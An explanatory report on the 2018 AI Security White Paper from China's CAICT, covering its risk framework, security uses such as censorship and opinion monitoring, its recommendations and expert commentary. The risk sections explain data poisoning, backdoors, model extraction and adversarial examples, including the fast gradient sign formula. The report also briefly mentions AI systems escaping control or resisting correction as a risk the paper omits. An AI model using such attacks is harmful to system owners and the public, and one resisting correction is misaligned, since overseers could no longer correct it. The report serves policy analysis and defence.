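# The 2018 AI Security White Paper of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology

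## Why the white paper was written, 2017 to 2018

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute in Beijing, published the *Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper* (人工智能安全白皮书) in September 2018. It covers the risks of AI, the uses of AI for protection and control, and how the state should manage both. In July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, had made AI a national priority and asked for laws, ethical norms and a system of supervision to go with it. Much of the white paper seems to be a response to that request.

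A Chinese book on the same subject, *人工智能安全*, dates the paper to 18 September 2018 and names CAICT's Security Research Institute as its author. DigiChina, a project now based at Stanford University that translates Chinese technology policy, posted the first English excerpts on 21 February 2019. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) covers the definition and framework in part I and the recommendations in part V, but omits parts II to IV. The framework can be checked against a Chinese source, because the same institute restated it on the first page of a sequel about data security, CAICT's *人工智能数据安全白皮书* (2019), and the two versions agree category by category. The restatement does not cover the recommendations, so this report relies on DigiChina's excerpts for those.

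### CAICT and the weight of its white papers

CAICT answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It used to be called the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research, and some people in the industry still use that name, according to DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018). Besides doing research, CAICT certifies equipment in the national 5G trials and takes part in the security review of network products under China's Cybersecurity Law, to which its experts contributed. Its experts also sit on working groups of TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. New America's *Profile* (2018), the original version of the *Knowledge Base* text, credits the academy in its subtitle with "significant regulatory roles".

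CAICT also helps to write policy. In its 2021 service brochure, *产品服务导册*, it says it has led the supporting work on drafting 17 national-level documents and 112 ministry-level ones since 2013. It lists the State Council's AI plan and MIIT's three-year action plan for the AI industry among the policies it supported. A promotional brochure may overstate such "support" (支撑), which could mean writing a chapter or supplying a few figures. But if the claim is roughly right, CAICT was elaborating in 2018 on a policy it had helped to prepare in 2017.

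The white paper is research and advice, not law or official policy. Its definition of AI security is what "the project team believes", and part V consists of suggestions that no company or agency had to follow. DigiChina describes CAICT's white papers as a guide to how CAICT and MIIT see a technology, and as an effort by MIIT to assert a role in fields where several parts of the party-state compete. If so, the paper is good evidence of thinking within MIIT but weaker evidence of what the party-state as a whole had decided.

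### One word for safety and security

The Chinese title contains the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security", and English translations of it have been inconsistent. DigiChina used "security" in the white paper's title in 2019, but its profile of CAICT from four months earlier mentions a recent white paper on "AI safety and ethics", which is almost certainly the same document. The white paper's translation also alternates between "public security" and "public safety". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated a later Chinese document as *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), and the accompanying summary uses both words in the phrase "AI security and safety standards".

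The choice between "safety" and "security" matters because the words suggest different problems. People who work on AI safety mostly worry about systems that fail or act in ways nobody intended, while AI security suggests hackers or national defence. CAICT's team put all of these under *anquan*, along with unemployment and the stability of the political system. "Security" is probably the better translation because so much of the paper concerns the state, but it has to cover accidents and faulty algorithms too.

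### What the State Council had asked for

The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Most of it is industrial strategy. *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), an early English version, sets targets for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion by 2030, when China should be the world's primary centre of AI innovation. The plan also includes a slower timetable for rules, with the first ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020, an initial body of AI law and the capacity for "AI security assessment and control" by 2025, and a more complete system by 2030.

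The State Council gave the details near the end, under what it called guarantee measures. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), these include research on civil and criminal liability for AI, on privacy, and on a way to trace decisions and hold someone accountable for them. Self-driving vehicles and service robots were to get safety rules first because they were closest to wide use. In a separate item, the State Council called for a system of "AI security supervision and evaluation" that would cover an algorithm from design through product development to use. It also wanted early warning of security problems, test methods, a shared test platform, and harsher penalties for data abuse. It told officials to watch employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

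The same plan describes AI as a tool for maintaining order. It predicts that AI will be able to detect and forecast trouble in infrastructure and society, notice changes in group psychology, and act early. This would improve "social governance", the official term for the state's management of society, including policing. CAICT reused this passage almost phrase by phrase when it explained what AI could do for security.

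The white paper borrowed again at the start of its recommendations. The State Council had written that China must raise the development of AI to the national strategic level, plan actively, and seize the initiative in a new stage of international competition. CAICT used nearly the same sentence, but applied it to AI *security*. Chinese policy writers routinely echo higher-level documents, so the borrowing is little evidence of conviction, but the change from development to security amounts to a claim that security deserves the rank the State Council had given to development.

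### Other institutes, and no clear regulator

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which is also under MIIT, responded before CAICT did, publishing a white paper on AI standards in January 2018. CESI's *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）* (2018) lists 30 contributors, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and the Chinese arms of IBM and Intel. One section, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives in English, covers safety, ethics and privacy.

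CESI was concerned that an AI system, once started, makes decisions without further instructions, and that its makers may be unable to foresee the risks. It argued that governments can control nuclear technology through the expensive infrastructure it requires, whereas anyone with the right skills can make AI products anywhere. Because the older means of control would not work for AI, CESI wanted design goals that match the interests and ethics of most people, and clear rules on who is liable when something goes wrong. It also warned that government departments might misuse personal data, a bolder warning than one might expect in a document about standards. Its argument started from the premise that AI will not develop unless the public trusts that the benefits far outweigh the harms. CAICT, writing eight months later, started from threats to cyberspace and the nation.

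The white paper is dated 18 September 2018, during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which MIIT co-sponsored. Xi Jinping had sent a letter to the opening the day before. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter* (2018) reports that he named law, security, employment, ethics and government as areas where AI raised new problems. On the 18th, a group of industry experts and academics announced the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development (the Chinese title uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safe" and "secure"). AI security was clearly under discussion at the time, and CAICT may have timed its paper to the conference, though this is a guess based on the dates.

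As He (2018), in *Security paramount in AI field*, reported for China Daily, the signatories wanted risk assessment and oversight wherever machines improve or replicate themselves. They also wanted a legal mechanism for assigning responsibility, and action against military abuse of AI that could threaten peace. In CAICT's summary a year later, the initiative also called for stronger data protection law and for technical approaches to AI that put less strain on privacy. A Tencent security manager, Yang Peng, told He that AI was itself the natural solution to security problems, because of the data it draws on. That is one half of CAICT's position too. (A Shanghai expert committee issued a document of nearly the same name in July 2019, which is easy to confuse with this one. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security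 Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019) lists its eight aims, from privacy protection to peaceful use.)

Paul Triolo, then an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Charlotte Stix, then at the University of Cambridge, attributed the appearance of so many documents in so short a time to growing competition among government organisations and advisory groups. In *Online Symposium*, written when DigiChina invited comments on the translated excerpts, they saw each group seeking a primary role in a new field, while no regulator clearly "owned" the oversight of AI. That oversight involved transport, medicine, e-commerce and nearly every other sector. CAICT's remit covered AI mainly in information and communications technology. CESI had aimed its paper more broadly, but its traditional business was technical standards, which did not include the ethical and safety questions in CAICT's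 paper. Two further bodies had appeared around the turn of 2018: a strategic advisory committee on AI, dominated by senior academicians, and a standards group with its own consulting team, where companies had more influence.

The text of the 2017 plan fits this account. The State Council gave the Ministry of Science and Technology the job of carrying the plan forward and encouraged think tanks of all kinds to study the major questions, but it named no agency in the item on security supervision. An institute under a different ministry was therefore encouraged to write, and the supervisory role was still unassigned. DigiChina's profile of CAICT makes a similar point about MIIT, although this is not quite independent support, since Triolo worked with DigiChina on its translations. CAICT and CESI share a parent ministry, so the rivalry cannot have been only between ministries.

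Triolo and Stix also compared China with the West. The Partnership on AI, a body of companies and non-profit groups with no government members, worked on many of the same safety questions. The European Union had an independent group of 52 experts, whose draft ethics guidelines had received more than 500 submissions. China lacked true non-governmental organisations that could do similar work, so the government would be involved by definition. Triolo and Stix expected this to make international agreement harder.

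### The starting point and the framework

CAICT's team opened with a short history of worry about AI, from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in 1942 to the Asilomar principles of 2017, a list of 23 guidelines for AI research that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk backed. The team then argued that AI creates risks for cyberspace and society, both because it is immature "at this stage" and because people can use it maliciously. They considered it immature because nobody can fully explain how its algorithms reach their results and because it depends heavily on data. But they also argued that AI can strengthen network defence and social governance by detecting threats, giving early warning and responding.

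From this the team derived a definition of AI security with three parts, here in paraphrase of DigiChina's English:

- reducing the immaturity of AI, and the risks that malicious applications pose to cyberspace and the nation;
- promoting the deep application of AI in cybersecurity and public safety;
- building a management system that keeps the development of AI safe and steady.

Each part becomes one dimension of what the paper calls an architecture: security risks, security applications and security management. Each dimension has six headings. The team described the dimensions as "independent and interdependent". They depend on each other mainly because management has to both control the risks and promote the applications.

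The second part of CAICT's definition is unusual because it counts using a program to screen what people write online as AI security, and information censorship is one of the six applications. Under a narrower definition, such a program would be just another use of AI, and a regulator would ask what harm it might do. The framework has no rule for applications that create risks of their own, such as a monitoring system that leaks the data it collects, and the body that would have to notice this conflict also has orders to spread the technology.

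The first part of the argument is weaker. If risk comes from immaturity and malice, it should shrink as the technology improves and the police catch offenders. But the white paper also lists structural unemployment as a risk, and AI puts people out of work when it performs well, without anyone intending harm. The paper adds societal and national risks to the four kinds that belong to cyberspace because AI is merging with the real economy, so trouble in cyberspace will pass more directly into society and politics. That reasoning explains the risk of a hacked power grid, but it does not really explain job losses. When CAICT restated the argument in 2019, it traced the risks to the technology's limitations and the breadth of its application (应用的广泛性), and breadth explains job losses much better than immaturity does.

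## The six kinds of risk it identified

The AI Security White Paper places four of its six risks in cyberspace: cybersecurity, data, algorithms and information. The other two are societal and national risk. Part I defines each kind in a sentence or so, listing problems without explaining how they arise. CAICT explained several of the mechanisms a year later in its sequel on data security, using examples that are not in the 2018 paper.

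### Four risks in cyberspace

One cybersecurity risk is a flaw in the software that AI developers borrow. Most of them build on a learning framework, a free package such as Google's TensorFlow that supplies the standard algorithms. The framework relies on many smaller packages by other people, and a flaw in the framework or any of those packages can pass into the products built on it. In its 2019 sequel, CAICT reported that security teams at the Chinese companies 360 and Tencent had repeatedly found such flaws in TensorFlow and two other frameworks, and that attackers could use them to alter or steal a system's data. Another risk is a backdoor, a weakness that somebody plants on purpose. A system with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a signal that only the attacker knows.

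The team also counted attacks that use AI as cybersecurity risks. CAICT later gave the example of what it called China's first AI crime, which police in Zhejiang province broke up in 2017. The hackers had trained a program to read captchas, the distorted images that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The program was right more than 95% of the time and had solved 25.9 billion captchas in its last three months. Fang Binxing and colleagues (2021), in *人工智能赋能网络攻击的安全威胁及应对策略*, expected AI to help with convincing impersonation and malicious code that picks its targets precisely.

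Data risk arises because a machine learning system derives its rules from examples, so bad examples produce bad rules. Examples can be skewed by accident. CAICT noted in 2019 that Chinese internet data mostly reflects young adults in wealthy regions, so a system trained on it will have few examples from people who are old, poor or living in remote areas. An attacker can also corrupt the examples deliberately, which is called data poisoning. For instance, an attacker might add malicious files labelled "harmless" to the thousands of files used to train a malware detector. The detector then draws the boundary between good and bad files in the wrong place and later lets the attacker's malware through. If the detector keeps learning from its users after release, the attacker can send it false reports instead.

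The third data problem in the white paper is leakage. Besides copying a database, an attacker can send the model many queries and use the answers to train a close imitation. The attacker can then reconstruct private information from the imitation. CAICT cited work by Reza Shokri and others showing that an outsider who knows little about a model can still infer whether a particular record was in its training data. If the model was trained on a clinic's records, that alone could reveal who had been a patient.

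Algorithmic risk covers faulty design, defective models and decisions that nobody can explain. The best-known defect is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model misjudges it. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks in Artificial Intelligence*, traced the problem to a mismatch between the boundary a model has learned and the real one. Wherever the two differ the model is wrong, and the attacker only has to push an input into that gap. One method they survey, the fast gradient sign method, does so in a single step:

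x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is an image written as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, J measures the model's error and ε is a small number. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error, and the attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it. The effects of these shifts add up. If a model's score were a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with weights averaging 0.01 in size, a shift of 0.02 in each pixel would move the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. That could easily change the classification, although few people would notice a 2% change in brightness. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

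Part V of the 2018 white paper lists poor robustness among the weaknesses of deep learning. DigiChina's translation has "against sample", which is almost certainly a mistake for "against adversarial samples".

The term "black box" in the white paper's list has two meanings. For the legal scholar Xu Feng (2019), in *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制*, an algorithm is a black box when its owner does not disclose how it works. Xu thought full transparency was impossible and wanted companies to briefly explain an algorithm's logic, assumptions and risks instead. CAICT's team wrote of "algorithm inexplicability", a harder problem that disclosure rules do not solve, because the engineers who built a system may be unable to explain why it reached a result even when they can see every number in it. Huawei's *AI安全白皮书* names this lack of explainability, together with the systems' complexity, as the root of poisoning,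 adversarial examples and backdoors. If Huawei is right, three of CAICT's four cyberspace risks have a common source.

Information risk is the kind English readers are most likely to misunderstand. In English, information security usually means keeping data confidential and intact, but CAICT's team meant the security of content, both what AI helps to spread and what smart products themselves produce. Zhu Shiqiang and Wang Yongheng (2021), in *基于人工智能的内容安全发展战略研究*, define content security partly as information meeting political, legal and moral requirements. Some of the dangers CAICT described in 2019 are familiar everywhere, such as recommendation programs that show people only what they already like, and faked videos like the one of Mark Zuckerberg that spread that June. But under a definition like Zhu and Wang's, a true statement can also be a risk if it fails the political requirement, so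 how large the risk looks depends on who sets the requirements. Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), who took part in DigiChina's symposium on the excerpts, observed that the Chinese system interprets "harmful" content fairly broadly.

### Risks to society and the state

Societal risk covers structural unemployment, which occurs when employers no longer need workers' skills, as well as damage to ethics and physical harm. CAICT later cited a forecast by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that within 15 years AI would be technically able to replace 40 to 50% of jobs. In DigiChina's translation, unemployment itself will "seriously affect ethics and morality" and may even endanger personal safety. CAICT more likely meant three separate effects of AI, since a faulty robot can injure someone even if nobody has lost a job.

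Jessica Cussins Newman, a research fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, praised the inclusion of societal risk. She wrote in DigiChina's symposium that it could help expose systemic threats that national authorities tend to neglect, although such threats could be "massively destabilizing". Kania viewed the category less favourably, because she expected the Chinese government to treat even unemployment as a threat to the regime. The two readings are compatible, since a government that fears unrest has reason both to pay attention to lost jobs and to silence the people who complain about losing them. The category does not specify which response counts as security.

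National risk combines military security with the security of the political system. The political concern is that AI will change what people read and therefore what they believe. In a later Chinese article, *人工智能影响政治安全的逻辑及其风险治理*, Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan partly blame a failure of gatekeeping in algorithmic recommendation, and argue that AI can leave some users more distant from official ideology and weaken public identification with the political system. Rui Zhong of the Wilson Center, another contributor to the symposium, took the white paper's definition to mean that regulators wanted to curb anything that might disrupt the work of the government or the Communist Party. Most governments would recognise foreign manipulation of an election as a security problem, but a category that also covers citizens changing their minds is much wider and harder to separate from the information risk already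 on the list.

### The call to avoid an arms race

In a long sentence on ethics in part V, CAICT's team said it wanted to make AI more consistent with human values, "avoid an AI arms race between countries", and let all of society share in the prosperity that AI creates. Each of these aims has a close counterpart in the Asilomar principles, which include value alignment, shared prosperity and avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The team mentioned the principles in part I, so it probably took the call to avoid an arms race from them, though it widened the scope from autonomous weapons to AI in general.

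In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), Gregory Allen treated the call as a sign of wider concern in China, which he had visited four times in the second half of 2018 to attend conferences and meet officials. Fu Ying, a senior legislator, had said in July 2018 that countries should cooperate to prevent the threat from AI. An official told Allen that AI might "lower the threshold of military action", because states that risk no casualties may be more willing to attack. A scholar at a military think tank favoured something like arms control, but doubted that anyone could monitor a technology so cheap and easy to spread. Allen also pointed out that the State Council's 2017 plan does not address arms races, so on this point CAICT went beyond the policy it was elaborating.

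Allen's statement that the white paper "calls upon the Chinese government" to avoid arms races is a little too strong. The sentence he describes isn't addressed to anyone in particular, and the paragraph around it is about setting up ethics research institutes. CAICT also has no authority over the armed forces. The call is decent evidence that avoiding arms races was a respectable idea in Beijing in 2018, but it is weak evidence about military plans.

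Allen judged that most of China's leadership saw greater military use of AI as inevitable and was pursuing it aggressively. Zeng Yi, an executive at a large Chinese defence company, told a conference in October 2018 that future battlegrounds would have "no people fighting", and predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. China was already exporting armed drones. Allen concluded that this conduct contradicted China's stated goal of avoiding an arms race but did not prove the goal insincere, because states have often deplored arms races while taking part in them. He found a stronger sign of insincerity in a Chinese position paper at the United Nations in April 2018, which supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons but defined them so narrowly that the ban would have achieved nothing.

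Kania objected to the white paper itself, and she quoted passages that DigiChina's excerpts leave out. The team warned that AI "can be used to build new-type military strike forces" and that intelligent weapons would make strikes more precise and control more remote. It described a trend towards a new arms race. But Kania wrote that it highlighted American and Russian efforts without acknowledging the Chinese military's own extensive investment, which Xi Jinping had personally urged.

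This is a fair criticism, and some Chinese writers were able to discuss the subject. At about the same time, Feng Yujun and Chen Yu, in *大国竞逐新军事革命与国际安全体系的未来*, named China alongside the United States and Russia as powers racing for new military technology. A ministry's institute may have had less freedom than they did. Still, the white paper says that an arms race is under way without saying that China is in it, so its advice to avoid one sounds meant for other countries. The habit has continued. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, warn that American military AI may set off a race, and recommend that China greatly strengthen its own military AI. According to *AI Safety in China #19*, Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called unchecked competition in AI a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect, at Davos in January 2025.

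The call is also in tension with the paper's appeal to China to seize the initiative in international competition. The team may have thought commercial rivalry was healthy and military rivalry dangerous, but Allen noted that many civilian and military AI products are identical or nearly so.

### One accident, several headings

The six headings overlap, as an invented example, not from the white paper, shows. Someone puts a few stickers on a stop sign. A driverless car misidentifies it as a speed limit sign, drives on and injures a pedestrian.

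Stickers on a stop sign could make a self-driving car mistake it for a speed limit sign and injure someone. The type of risk depends on why the stickers work. If they exploit a gap in what the car's model has learned, they are an adversarial example and the risk is algorithmic. If they work because an attacker slipped photographs of stickered stop signs, labelled as speed limits, into the training data, it is a data risk. If they trigger a backdoor in the framework the manufacturer used to build the car's software, it is a cybersecurity risk. The injury is a societal risk in all three cases, and if the car belonged to an army, the case could also be a national risk.

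Specialists disagree about how to classify even ordinary adversarial examples. CAICT's 2019 sequel, a report on data security, put such attacks under that heading because the altered input is data. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* describes the manipulation of AI systems as a new type of cybersecurity attack. Neither classification is wrong, because the taxonomy mixes technical causes, such as a poisoned data set, with consequences, such as an injury, and a single event has both.

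The overlap does little harm to an engineer going through a checklist, because checking for the same danger twice is better than missing it. It matters more to a government. Officials who counted incidents by heading would count this crash at least twice, and they could not tell from the headings whether the transport regulator or the cybersecurity regulator should investigate. The white paper came close to a better arrangement when it said that risks in cyberspace pass into society and politics. A grid of causes against consequences would have expressed that idea without forcing each event under one heading.

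### What has no heading

Maarten Van Horenbeeck, a cybersecurity fellow at New America, found the framework's omissions more interesting than its contents. He thought it dealt with problems that China could fix while using more AI, and mostly avoided privacy and individual rights, which might restrict growth. The risk list covers privacy only as the disclosure of data, so a company that collects far too much personal data but guards it well creates no risk under that heading. The team was aware of the issue, since the recommendations mention excessive use of personal information. CAICT partly fixed the list in 2019 by adding excessive data collection as a separate risk.

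The larger omission is the risk of AI systems escaping human control, for instance by resisting correction or pursuing goals their makers never intended. The nearest heading, algorithmic risk, covers defects in a model, not a capable system that people can no longer stop. The word "controllable" occurs several times in the paper, but it mostly refers to technology that China can develop and supply without depending on foreigners.

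The white paper echoes the Asilomar principles on human values, prosperity and the arms race. Making AI consistent with human values is close to what researchers now call alignment. But the paper's framework leaves out the principles that call for strict control of systems that improve or copy themselves, and for planning against catastrophic risks. The reason may be its view, stated near the end of part V, that AI technology is "inherently neutral" and that people could apply it maliciously. Anyone who starts from that premise will look for danger in bad actors and immature products, and will have little reason to ask what a mature system might do unprompted. The white paper also recommends international research to move AI from specialised towards general intelligence, without warning of any danger in doing so.

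CAICT did not give loss of control its own heading in the 2018 framework or in the restatement a year later, though Part II, the untranslated discussion of risks, may touch on it. The omission was understandable when AI systems could each do only a few things, but other people in the same circles were already worried. The Shanghai initiative, from the same month as the white paper, covered self-improving machines. The 2019 standardization paper that CSET translated warned that autonomy could lead algorithms to improve themselves. Years later, as *AI Safety in China #24* reports, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of general AI but gave it only medium-to-low priority.

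## The uses of AI and the rules it proposed

After the six risks, part I of the AI Security White Paper lists six ways to use AI for security: network protection, data management, information censorship, smart security, financial risk control and public opinion monitoring. DigiChina's translation has only one sentence on each use. CAICT's 2019 sequel on data security has working examples of most of them, which show more clearly what the systems do and where they fail.

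### The six applications

Network protection means finding intruders and malicious software. Older antivirus programs compare each file with a list of known threats, so a criminal can often get past them by changing the code a little. A machine learning system looks for features that malicious files tend to share. CAICT described a method from the Dalian police that turns a program's code into an image and trains a model on images from known families of malware. A new variant of an old program should produce a similar image, which the model can recognise. CAICT acknowledged that the most carefully targeted attacks are often one of a kind, which leaves too few examples to learn from, and that traditional methods still work well against them.

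Data management systems sort an organisation's files by sensitivity, prevent leaks and help trace those that still happen. A program might group thousands of unlabelled documents by subject, let staff adjust the groups, and then mask the names and numbers in the files that need protection. If it also maps how data normally moves, investigators can follow a leaked file back towards its source.

Smart security is mostly about protecting physical places. An ordinary surveillance camera records a crime for the police to watch afterwards, whereas software that recognises faces or behaviour can raise an alarm at the time. The white paper called this a move from passive defence to active judgement. CAICT's sequel mentions two failures. Researchers at the University of Leuven in Belgium found in April 2019 that a printed pattern was enough to evade an AI video surveillance system. Two months earlier,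 the Chinese face recognition company SenseNets (深网视界) had leaked data on more than 2.5 million people, including identity card details, face images and locations, which was the kind of data risk that CAICT warned about.

Financial risk control covers credit scoring and fraud detection, and CAICT also wanted AI to help officials supervise financial transactions. One bank used a system from the Chinese start-up Fourth Paradigm to check online payments. According to CAICT, the system caught 58.8% more fraudulent transactions than rules written by experts and cut the cost of reviewing cases by 30%. CAICT also reported that an American credit platform had wrongly given lower credit scores to immigrants who were not fluent in English.

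Information censorship and public opinion monitoring both involve reading what people post online. A censorship system looks for individual items to remove, and the white paper describes it as a way to help human reviewers work faster. Such help is attractive because there is so much to review. CAICT reported that the search company Baidu had dealt with 14.54 billion harmful items in the first half of 2018, about half of them pornographic and a sixth related to gambling. A monitoring system looks for patterns across many posts, such as a sudden rise in anger about a local official, and reports them to the authorities. CAICT expected monitoring to improve social governance and protect national security.

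### The detection tools CAICT built

CAICT was developing such systems itself. In its 2019 sequel, it reported that it had trained a model on its own samples to recognise illegal content such as pornography and material involving terrorism or violence. It claimed that the model was more than 97% accurate, a 17% improvement on traditional methods, and 110 times as fast. For online fraud, it claimed 95% accuracy in identifying fraudulent websites, 90% for fraudulent accounts and 92% for counterfeit apps.

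These are CAICT's own claims from 2019, and they are hard to interpret because it did not describe the tests or define "accuracy". CAICT reported 83% accuracy for the bank's fraud system and called this a 316% improvement, which implies that the experts' rules had scored about 20%. Accuracy here probably does not mean the share of all payments judged correctly, because most payments are honest and a system that approved everything would score well above 20%. The figure is more likely the share of flagged payments that were fraudulent.

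If the 97% for illegal content is instead the share of all items judged correctly, most of the posts the system flags could still be legal. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are illegal, and that the system correctly classifies 97% of both legal and illegal posts. It would catch 9,700 of the 10,000 illegal posts, but it would also flag 29,700 legal ones, about three-quarters of all flagged posts. Human reviewers would still have far less to read, 39,400 posts instead of a million. But if the system deleted flagged posts without human review, it would remove all 29,700 of those legal posts.

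CAICT may also have chosen a fairly easy task, since pornography looks much the same wherever it appears, while whether a news story is sensitive can depend on irony, the date or who is in favour. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese researchers say they've developed an AI text censor*, keyword-based programs struggle to reach 70% accuracy on text, and AI had raised this to about 80% before a team from Shenyang Ligong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences claimed more than 91% for a system that could filter "sensitive information" from online news.

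### Political control

DigiChina (2019) asked eight experts to comment on the white paper, and two of them saw these applications as protecting political control. Elsa Kania considered the team's treatment of technical risks rigorous, but saw an ideological side to its interest in censorship and opinion monitoring. She wrote that social governance often includes coercive attempts to shape and control society. She hoped that American and Chinese researchers would work together on AI safety, but wanted them to acknowledge from the start that their priorities might differ.

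Rui Zhong saw the two applications as a continuation of existing policy on the media and online speech. She expected Party officials, including those in cells inside China's largest AI incubators, to check that communications tools complied. She also predicted further draft policies that would specify which content AI should be able to detect.

Automatic filtering is also used outside China. CAICT cited a tool for finding terrorist propaganda that the British Home Office had announced in February 2018, and many governments police the categories CAICT named for its own model. But such a model learns from whatever examples its owner labels as illegal. Anyone who can change the labels can turn a pornography filter into a filter for political criticism, so the harmless categories CAICT named offer little reassurance. Opinion monitoring is even harder to defend as crime prevention, because most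 of the people whose views it collects have broken no law. Kania and Zhong seem to be right about opinion monitoring at least, and the team gave national security as one of its purposes.

To spread these uses, the AI Security White Paper also recommended that AI companies work with cybersecurity companies, which hold the databases of flaws and past incidents that AI needs for training. It recommended a similar partnership with companies that supply public security, where AI was already starting to help with surveillance, investigations and the management of public opinion.

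### Privacy, liability and ethics

The framework has six management headings: laws and policies, standards, technical methods, security assessment, a skilled workforce, and a "controllable ecology" (roughly, an AI industry without dangerous gaps or dependencies). The eight recommendations in part V expand on these and add cooperation between companies, international exchange and public education.

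The AI Security White Paper described China's existing privacy rules as too scattered to form a system. It proposed a single Personal Information Protection Law that would draw on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. The Chinese law would define personal information, protect users' right to know, give data processors more responsibility and prevent the excessive use of personal data.

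Because the white paper recommended a law based on the GDPR, Maarten Van Horenbeeck's criticism that CAICT mostly avoided privacy and individual rights is too strong for the paper as a whole. In the symposium, he argued that the framework did not address which uses of AI are appropriate from the standpoint of individual rights, and that CAICT eroded the idea of privacy by naming censorship and opinion monitoring as uses. His criticism is accurate for the framework in part I.

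The details of the proposal give more support to Van Horenbeeck's view. As CAICT explained in 2019, the GDPR lets people see, correct and delete the data that others hold about them, but the 2018 white paper listed only the right to know. In the same passage, it recommended that the law ensure that AI's "reasonable requirements" for data are met. The GDPR also leaves most police work to a separate European directive, so a law modelled on it need not restrict smart security or opinion monitoring. The recommendations would protect people mainly against companies, and none of them would require the state to give up a particular use of AI. Van Horenbeeck did not think the United States had done much better. The published outcomes of a White House summit on AI in May 2018 mentioned privacy only once, in connection with government data.

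The white paper was vaguer about liability. It observed that Chinese law did not clearly define who is responsible for what when people design, make, sell and use AI products. Someone injured by a driverless car, for example, might want to sue its owner, its manufacturer or the supplier of its software. The white paper called for legislation to settle such cases in advance but did not propose a rule for doing so.

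The AI Security White Paper proposed that universities, research institutes and companies set up research bodies, under the government's guidance, to write norms for the goals of AI research and for the behaviour of designers and developers. The proposal appears in the passage on ethics that also calls for avoiding an arms race.

Justin Sherman, a cybersecurity fellow at New America, cited the paper to argue that it is inaccurate to say China has no regard for AI ethics. CAICT's team, he argued, raised many of the same issues as Western researchers, including biased training data and defective models. He was responding to a claim he often heard in democratic countries, that China has an enormous advantage in AI because Chinese society does not care about ethics, and that democracies only hold themselves back by worrying about biased or vulnerable algorithms. Sherman saw room for cooperation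 on the issues that both sides had raised.

Sherman is right about the sweeping version of the claim, since a single serious counterexample refutes it. A more careful version would be that Chinese researchers discuss ethics while companies and police forces ignore them. A white paper can't refute that, because it is part of the discussion. But the argument Sherman was opposing depends on the sweeping version. If Chinese institutions take even some of these problems seriously, democracies have less reason to treat their own safety work as a handicap.

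### Supervision and testing

The white paper recommends trial supervision of four areas: recommendation algorithms, driverless cars, service robots and smart homes. The 2017 plan had already singled out driverless vehicles and service robots for early safety rules. Recommendation algorithms are the more revealing addition, because they were already in wide use and the paper's main concern about them was what people would read. The framework also calls for technical systems to monitor AI risks, give early warning and support an emergency response.

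Several government departments would have to share this work. The white paper called for the state to improve the arrangement as the industry developed, but did not name a lead department, perhaps because an institute under one ministry was in no position to choose one. It also called for companies to regulate themselves, with closer government supervision, and paid special attention to the large internet platforms because they hold so much data.

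The AI Security White Paper proposed standards that supervisors could measure products against. Research institutes, technology companies and independent testing bodies would work together to draft standards for networks, data, algorithms and finished products. Developers would use them in design, and testers would use them to check the results. The white paper also proposed shared libraries of test samples, a set of testing tools, a register of experts and a public platform for testing and certification.

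A tester could use such a library to run thousands of slightly altered road signs through a car's vision system and count the mistakes. This is probably the most practical of the proposals, because it replaces a vague demand for security with a number that others can check. But the recommendation does not set a passing score or specify whether a company could sell a product that failed. Companies would also help write the standards for their own products. CAICT already certified telecommunications equipment and was an obvious candidate to do some of the testing, so it had an interest in the proposal too.

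The white paper also recommended that China take an active part in international standards, including those of the joint ISO/IEC committees on information security and AI, and follow the ethics standards of the engineers' association IEEE. It suggested a regular dialogue on AI between the governments of major countries. Sherman thought that some common standards would benefit everyone, as the rules that let computer networks connect have done. But in his contribution to the symposium he warned that governments can use other standards as cover for censorship and surveillance, citing China's proposals at the United Nations for a code of conduct in cyberspace as an example. He wanted democratic governments to take part in the standards work and watch it closely.

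### Chips, skills and jobs

The first of the eight recommendations was that China develop its own sensors, AI chips and basic algorithms, so that foreign suppliers could not have a "stranglehold" on its AI industry. The white paper described that industry as an inverted triangle, with many applications resting on a narrow base of fundamental technology. It also recommended importing foreign technology, absorbing it and improving on it, so it did not call for immediate self-sufficiency.

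Home-grown chips would reduce the danger of a foreign government cutting off the supply, but they would do little about most of the technical risks in the white paper. A model trained on poisoned data is just as dangerous on a Chinese chip as on an American one, and software written in China can also be insecure. The same recommendation includes a more direct remedy. The team said that research on AI security lagged behind research on applications, and it called for more investment and for platforms where researchers could practise attacking and defending AI systems.

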